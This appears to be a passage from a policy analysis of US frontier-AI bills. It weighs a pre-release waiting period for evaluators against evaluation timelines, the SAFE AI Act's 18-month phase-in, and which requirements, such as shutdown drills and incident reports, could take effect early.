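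The waiting period is unusual because it requires no finding that a model is dangerous. It gives evaluators time to examine the model, and a regulator can enforce it by checking dates. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a 60-day wait would have ended before the study did, while a 90-day wait would have left about two weeks to act on it. Deciding when the rule applies is harder, because someone must judge whether a model is "much stronger". And if AI progress doubles in speed, a company forgoes twice as much progress for each day it waits, so the pressure to shorten the period will grow as the checks become more important. The rule would work better if the wait lasted until the evaluators had reported, with a maximum length to prevent indefinite delay.

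The bills also have a timing problem. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although its emergency powers would apply almost immediately. The delay is partly justified. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. The same objection applies to any bill that requires a regulator to judge whether a model is acceptably safe. It applies much less to shutdown drills, incident reports, access for examiners and limits on computing power, which Congress could bring into force while evaluators develop methods for the rest.
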